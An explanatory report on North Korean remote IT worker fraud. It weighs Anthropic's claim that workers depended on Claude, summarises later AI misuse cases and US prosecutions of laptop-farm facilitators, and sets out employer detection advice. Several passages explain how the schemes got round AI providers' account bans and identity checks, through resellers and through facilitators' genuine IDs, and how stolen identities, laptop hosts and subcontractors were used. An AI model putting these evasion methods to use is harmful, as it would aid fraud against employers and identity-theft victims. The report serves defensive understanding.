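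The workforce figures do not show the expected growth either. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's total for early 2025 was lower than its total for 2021. The later count was deliberately conservative, and early 2025 may have been too soon to see an effect, so the lower total is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

According to Fortune, the thousands of men sent are "trained in information technology" and also use AI. McKenzie's caller, Jasmine, was untrained, but her cell did not expect her to program.

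Anthropic acknowledges that the scheme also worked before chatbots were common. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, found a cell manager's financial records showing income from 2022, the year before Claude's public release. AI cannot have made that early income possible, but it could have allowed less skilled people to join later. That is the part of Anthropic's argument that most needs evidence.

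### The case for Anthropic's reading

Anthropic has seen far more than it published, so a handful of simulated prompts is a poor guide to how strong its evidence was. If its investigators read months of conversations in which the same user needed step-by-step help with every simple component, they would have good reason to think he could not program. Recorded Future's videos of workers reading out wrong answers also suggest that those workers lacked the skills for the job.

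Anthropic's later cases also make it more believable that a model could replace a missing programmer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. It also describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude at once to develop guidance software for weapons, with one writing code, one reviewing it and one doing research. By contrast, the users in the August 2025 case study mostly seem to have asked about one file or one error at a time.

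These cases are imperfect comparisons. The Yemeni group already knew its hardware, and its guided-rocket test appears to have failed. But building a settings page for an employer is much easier than guiding a rocket, and the employer's code and the worker's colleagues give the model plenty to work from.

For a broader comparison, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that a user's technical skill only weakly predicted how much AI helped. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). A gap this small would be expected if the model was supplying much of the skill, although the number of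 techniques does not measure how well they were used.

Coding models have improved greatly since August 2025 and can now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, so Anthropic's claim may be closer to the truth now than when the company made it. Someone who could not have held a frontend job with the Claude of 2025 might manage with a current model, provided he could describe the task and get through the meetings. But honest developers also give AI much more of their work than they used to, so heavy reliance on it is now weaker evidence that an employee is a fraud.

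### Contagious Interview

The same August 2025 report also covers Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign that is easy to confuse with the IT worker scheme. Its operators pose as employers rather than job applicants. They approach software developers with fake job offers and send them coding tests that contain malware, in an attempt to break into their computers.

On 22 October 2024, somebody from this campaign created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the user abandoned the other two. The user sent no prompts from any of the four. Anthropic describes all four as "detected and banned", but its more detailed description says it banned only two. Based on the campaign's past behaviour, Anthropic guesses that the group might have wanted Claude's help with tasks such as improving its malware and making its coding tests more convincing.

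Anthropic could act quickly against Contagious Interview because the accounts used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. The IT workers, by contrast, had been using Claude to apply for jobs and do them before Anthropic banned their accounts. The success against Contagious Interview shows that matching known indicators can work, but it gives little evidence of how well Anthropic can spot an IT worker whose details nobody has published.

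Security firms' names for the groups add to the confusion. Anthropic lists "Famous Chollima" as a name for the people behind Contagious Interview, while Eldritch and García use it for the IT workers. Recorded Future calls the workers PurpleDelta and the malware group PurpleBravo, but sees signs of overlap between them. The groups may also share people. Expel's *Inside Lazarus* describes a group that attacks cryptocurrency developers and heavily uses ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor. Expel suspects that the group's members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers.

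### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic has not published another IT worker case in its main threat reports since August 2025. Its September 2026 report covers operations in seven areas that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The sections on hacking, weapons, biology and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) include no North Korean IT worker case. There are also none among the nine influence operations or the surveillance cases, most of which involve China and Iran.

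The fraud section describes only a network of dating apps run from China. Its operators used Claude for thousands of fake personas and paid real people to appear on video calls, much as IT worker cells combine chatbots with stand-ins.

This is weak evidence that the workers have stopped using Claude. Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" cases, and by 2026 the IT worker scheme was no longer novel. The June 2026 study also does not show whether the workers have stopped. Guru and colleagues anonymised its 832 accounts and selected them for malicious cyber activity, which would not normally include building web pages for an employer.

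Anthropic also tightened its rules on who may use Claude in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans companies controlled by owners in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, wherever the companies operate. In principle, this would exclude a North Korean front company in Laos that admitted who owned it, but it would not stop a worker who signs up as an American freelancer.

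The newer identity checks are more relevant to the workers. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as an account operating from an unsupported country, it can require the user to prove their identity and ban those who fail. It lists China, Russia and Iran as examples but does not mention North Korea. Most of the workers abroad, however, are in China. Users have to show a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

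The check should make it harder to use the edited scans and invented documents that many personas rely on. It is less likely to stop a worker whose facilitator is willing to show his own face and genuine licence. Workers may also be able to avoid the check by buying access through a reseller. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind one unauthorised platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

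## The US prosecutions and how the scheme adapted

OpenAI and Anthropic could see what their users typed, but not the laptops or bank accounts used for the jobs. American prosecutors have seized many of the laptops and traced some of the wages. Their cases document in detail how the scheme operated in the United States, and the people they have sent to prison are facilitators.

### The Wang case

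In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison. From about 2021 to October 2024 they helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 100 American companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 people. The scheme brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

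Kejia Wang managed the American side. In a June 2025 indictment, the Justice Department (2025) alleged that a Chinese national who ran an IT company in North Korea told him to set up an American firm through which the company's employees could find work. Wang registered Hopana Tech at his home address in January 2021. He and Zhenxing Wang later added two more shell companies, Tony WKJ and Independent Lab. The three companies had no employees, but they made the workers look like contractors from American software firms and gave employers somewhere to send the wages. A payment company once asked Kejia Wang why another firm had paid him for the work of "Wandee C.", a stolen identity. He replied that Wandee was his engineer and that he had outsourced him to that firm.

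People overseas picked the identities and looked up more than 700 Americans on a background check service. They then forged documents that combined a worker's photo with a real person's details. One worker became "Thomas H." and applied to a California software firm in December 2022. The firm hired him as an engineer and sent his laptop to Kejia Wang's house. Zhenxing Wang received it and installed remote desktop software. Over the next 15 months, the firm paid "Thomas H." almost $199,000.

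Kejia Wang supervised at least five hosts, who together held hundreds of computers. He tracked how many laptops each host had and how much money each one generated. He paid a host in New York about $36,500 in 19 transfers, most with notes such as "NY November Laptops". Another host was on active duty in the US military and held a Secret clearance.

A California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment hired three of the group's personas in early 2024 and paid them about $77,000 in total. Between 19 January and 2 April, someone overseas used one of the personas' laptops to download technical files from the company's servers. Some were marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. The worker using this laptop called himself "Lan Duc N.", a name the group had used at a semiconductor distributor until a few weeks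 earlier.

Kejia Wang knew that he was helping North Koreans, and in 2023 he travelled to China to meet the group's overseas members, including a North Korean former classmate. Prosecutors alleged that Zhenxing Wang knew the workers were abroad and using false identities, but not that he knew whom they worked for. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit identity theft. Neither pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions. A facilitator can therefore get more than seven years in prison even if prosecutors don't prove that he knew about North Korea.

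### The other facilitators

Christina Chapman ran a much larger operation from her Arizona home, where agents seized more than 90 laptops, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She also shipped 49 devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Fortune (2025) reported that she told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved.

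Other defendants supplied identities. Oleksandr Didenko ran a website where workers could buy or rent them, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Three men, including a soldier at Fort Gordon in Georgia, lent their own names, according to the department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince hosted laptops in separate schemes.

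| Facilitator | Role | Companies and identities | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Ran a laptop farm | 309 US companies, 68 stolen identities | Over $17 million in revenue; she made $176,850 | 102 months (July 2025) |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold identities, paid laptop hosts | 40 US companies, up to 871 identities | Forfeits over $1.4 million | 60 months (February 2026) |
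| Alexander Travis | Lent his identity, hosted a laptop | His own identity | Received at least $51,397; forfeits $193,265 | 12 months (March 2026) |
| Jason Salazar | Lent his identity, hosted a laptop | His own identity | Received at least $4,500; forfeits $409,876 | No prison term announced (March 2026) |
| Audricus Phagnasay | Lent his identity, hosted a laptop | His own identity | Received at least $3,450; forfeits $681,926 | No prison term announced (March 2026) |
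| Matthew Knoot | Ran a laptop farm | At least 4 US companies, one stolen identity | Over $250,000 in wages; he received $15,100 | 18 months (May 2026) |
| Erick Prince | Ran a staffing firm, hosted laptops | At least 64 US companies | Over $943,069 in wages; he received $89,000 | 18 months (May 2026) |

The three men in the Georgia case have to forfeit far more than they were paid. Phagnasay has to forfeit almost 200 times the minimum he is known to have received. The three forfeitures total about $1.285 million, close to the $1.28 million that employers paid in the whole case, so the court seems to have made each man liable for all the wages earned in his name. Knoot and Prince had to forfeit only what the workers had paid them.

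### What the clean-up costs employers

Cleaning up after a North Korean IT worker may cost a company more than the worker's wages. In Prince's case, employers paid more than $943,069 in wages, then spent over $1 million auditing and repairing their devices, systems and networks.

In the January 2025 indictment, the Justice Department counted more than $1 million in clean-up costs at three companies and about $866,255 in wages from ten. The clean-up total probably understates the full cost, because the other companies may have had expenses that nobody added up.

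Employers in Knoot's case incurred more than $500,000 in costs, compared with just over $250,000 in wages. In the Wang case, the software firm that hired "Thomas H." incurred about $282,000 in repair costs, legal fees and other losses, or 1.4 times his wages. An online media company in Massachusetts paid another persona $31,365 over about five months and spent $63,750 afterwards. Firing a worker quickly may not reduce the clean-up costs much, since the company still has to check everything the worker could have accessed.

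Clean-up in the Wang scheme cost employers at least $3 million, less than the wages they paid, which came to at least $5 million. This may be because many of the 100 companies reported no costs or did little checking. Employers got some work in return for the wages, but the clean-up was pure loss. They are unlikely to recover much of that money from the facilitators. The court ordered Knoot, for example, to pay his victims $15,100, about 3% of what they had spent.

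### Why the North Koreans stay out of reach

Of the many North Koreans prosecutors have charged, the largest group is the 14 people indicted in St. Louis in December 2024, who worked for two North Korean companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia. Prosecutors say in the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* that the conspiracy earned at least $88 million in about six years. The companies employed at least 130 "IT Warriors" and held "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. If 130 people worked throughout the six years, they averaged about $9,400 a month each, close to the $10,000 a month that superiors demanded from some of them.

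By then the government had seized about $2.3 million from this group, less than 3% of the $88 million. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the companies and the people charged.

The main obstacle to prosecuting the workers is that many live in countries that won't hand them over. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or North Korea, so it has little chance of trying anyone who stays there. Jin Sung-il and Pak Jin-Song, the two North Koreans charged in Prince's case, lived in the Chinese province of Liaoning and are fugitives. The problem is not limited to North Koreans, since the eight people still wanted in the Wang case are Chinese and Taiwanese. Foreigners are easier to catch in countries that cooperate with American courts. Poland extradited Didenko, and the Netherlands is holding Pedro Alonso de los Reyes, a Mexican charged in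 Prince's case, for extradition.

Facilitators are also easier to identify than the workers, who give employers and banks somebody else's name. The employer has the address where it sent the laptop, and the bank has a record of who opened the account.

The US government mostly has to rely on seizures, rewards and sanctions against people abroad. On 28 October 2026, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering cryptocurrency for Amnokgang (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). It also sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok, who allegedly leads a delegation of IT workers in Russia and makes sure they meet their earnings targets. Sanctions can make it harder for these men to move money but cannot imprison them.

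### AI in the court record

The Wang and Prince indictments do not allege that anyone used AI. The Wang indictment mentions AI only to describe the defence contractor's business. The government's announcements about the facilitators in the table and the 14 North Koreans do not mention workers using AI either.

Most of the conduct with known dates in these cases ended before OpenAI's first report in February 2025. Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). Knoot's ended with an FBI search in August 2023. The scheme in Prince's case ended in August 2024, and the Wangs' ended in October 2024. However, ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so the workers could have used it in the later part of these schemes.

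The charges do not mention AI, but that is weak evidence that the workers did not use it. Prosecutors had to prove crimes such as fraud, identity theft and money laundering, and it makes no legal difference whether a chatbot wrote the cover letter. The evidence may also be somewhere prosecutors cannot search. A worker in China could have had ChatGPT open on his own computer while he controlled a laptop in New Jersey, and the person hosting the laptop might never have known.

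The court record is more useful for showing what workers could do before chatbots were common. Prosecutors allege that Jin Sung-il got a job developing a large retailer's mobile app in June 2021, with an expected salary of $120,000 a year, and kept it until March 2022. That same month, according to a June 2025 Justice Department announcement, another North Korean, Kim Kwang Jin, stole about $740,000 in cryptocurrency from a company in Atlanta. He allegedly changed the source code of two of its smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency automatically. The alleged conduct in both cases predates ChatGPT, so if the allegations are true, at least some workers or their teammates could program without it. The workers whom Anthropic later described as dependent on Claude may have been different people with less training.

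Some of the older personas were also crude. The St. Louis group built websites for its fake companies that contained nonsense about someone who "loves pain because it is pain", apparently a translation of the Latin filler text that designers put on unfinished pages. A chatbot could have written a plausible company description in seconds. The cases cannot show whether such improvements later got workers more jobs.

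### The October 2026 action

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices and charges brought in Ohio against 14 people. Prosecutors accuse the two men arrested, Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Pena Carrillo of Texas, of helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 70 American companies. The jobs brought in about $3 million between 2019 and July 2025. Ten of the other defendants are based in China, and the names of the remaining two are still under seal.

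The 187 devices came from an operation in Texas, where the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes between 21 and 25 September. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that the Justice Department announced the Ohio charges and the Texas seizures together but did not reply when asked whether they were connected. The devices therefore can't be taken as evidence against the 14 people charged.

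The Ohio charges cover a period that includes some months after OpenAI's first report, but the announcement does not mention AI use either. Researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

### How the scheme adapted

The FBI published a notice on the same day that describes how the workers are responding to arrests and better detection. One change is that they now run more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that a single raid does less damage. The seizures fit this description:

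| Search | Places | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Wang case, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
| Searches in 14 states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and remote-access devices | Under 5 |

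The table does not prove the trend, because these are separate investigations and Chapman's laptop farm was unusually large. Some of the suspected farms in Texas may also have had no devices to seize. But the fall is steep, and the workers have a clear reason to spread their laptops out, even though doing so probably costs them more because they need more hosts.

The workers now also pay Americans to verify false identities, ship packages and give fingerprints, in addition to hosting laptops and standing in for them on camera. The St. Louis group was already paying Americans to stand in at interviews and meetings. Workers also rent established social media or professional networking accounts, whose years of genuine activity are harder to fake than a new profile.

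Some recruits don't know whom they are helping. The workers advertise simple freelance tasks on ordinary job boards and invent a reason for needing help. They may pose as Chinese people who need a temporary American presence or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Like the cell Nisos watched, they look for people short of money. The FBI says they prefer those who will not ask questions.

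Workers are also subcontracting the jobs they get at Western companies. A worker may hire a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do the job for a fraction of the salary. Other freelancers apply "manually" to as many jobs as they can in a set time. The state's team then acts more like an employment agency that keeps most of the pay.

Subcontracting also makes it harder to tell who is behind a fraud. An employer might trace the person doing the work to Lagos and never find the North Korean who hired him. The FBI argues that North Korea is the only country that puts state resources and technical talent into employment fraud on this scale. That is a reason to suspect North Korea when investigators find a large, organised team, but a much weaker one when they find a single freelancer using a false name.

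Workers have also adapted by hiring people to visit companies or the homes of laptop hosts to intimidate them, according to the part of the notice that Greig quotes. They are also looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (Potomac Local News, 30 October 2026) reported that a Virginia man with a top secret clearance had admitted helping workers get remote jobs. He is due to be sentenced on 28 January.

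### Combining weak signals

The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means checking identity and behaviour at several points, from application through employment, and looking at the results together. It tells employers not to rely on any single sign of a North Korean worker. Remote desktop software, an unexpected device plugged into a laptop, or a new bank account can each have an innocent explanation, but an employee who has all three and has also changed address several times deserves a closer look.

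The FBI advises departments to share these clues with each other, because IT staff can see the software and devices, human resources has the addresses, and payroll has the bank accounts.

One signal is not enough to identify North Korean workers reliably. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants are North Korean workers, and a check flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 90 workers and 1,998 honest people, so about 96% of those flagged would be innocent. If the company investigated only applicants who were also flagged by a second, unrelated check with the same error rates, it would investigate 81 workers and about 40 honest people, but it would miss 19 workers instead of 10.

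Combining real signals helps less than it does in the invented example, because real signals are rarely unrelated. Someone who travels a lot may use both a VPN and remote desktop software. Even in the invented example, a third of the people left are innocent, so the company should treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, which could harm honest employees and shut out qualified applicants. It is especially wary of lists of banned names, because the workers often use real people's names and a list could stop a victim of identity theft from getting a job.

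The FBI says employers can make things harder for the workers by requiring a US passport, asking for several forms of identification, checking identity live or using E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that a person may work in the United States. But these checks can fail if the person doing them is part of the fraud. In Prince's case, prosecutors allege that Emanuel Ashtor, who is awaiting trial, certified a worker's passport as genuine while knowing it was fake. A facilitator can also pass an employer's identity check, like Anthropic's, by using his own name. The three men in the Georgia case did this with video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The FBI wants employers to keep verifying identity after they hire.
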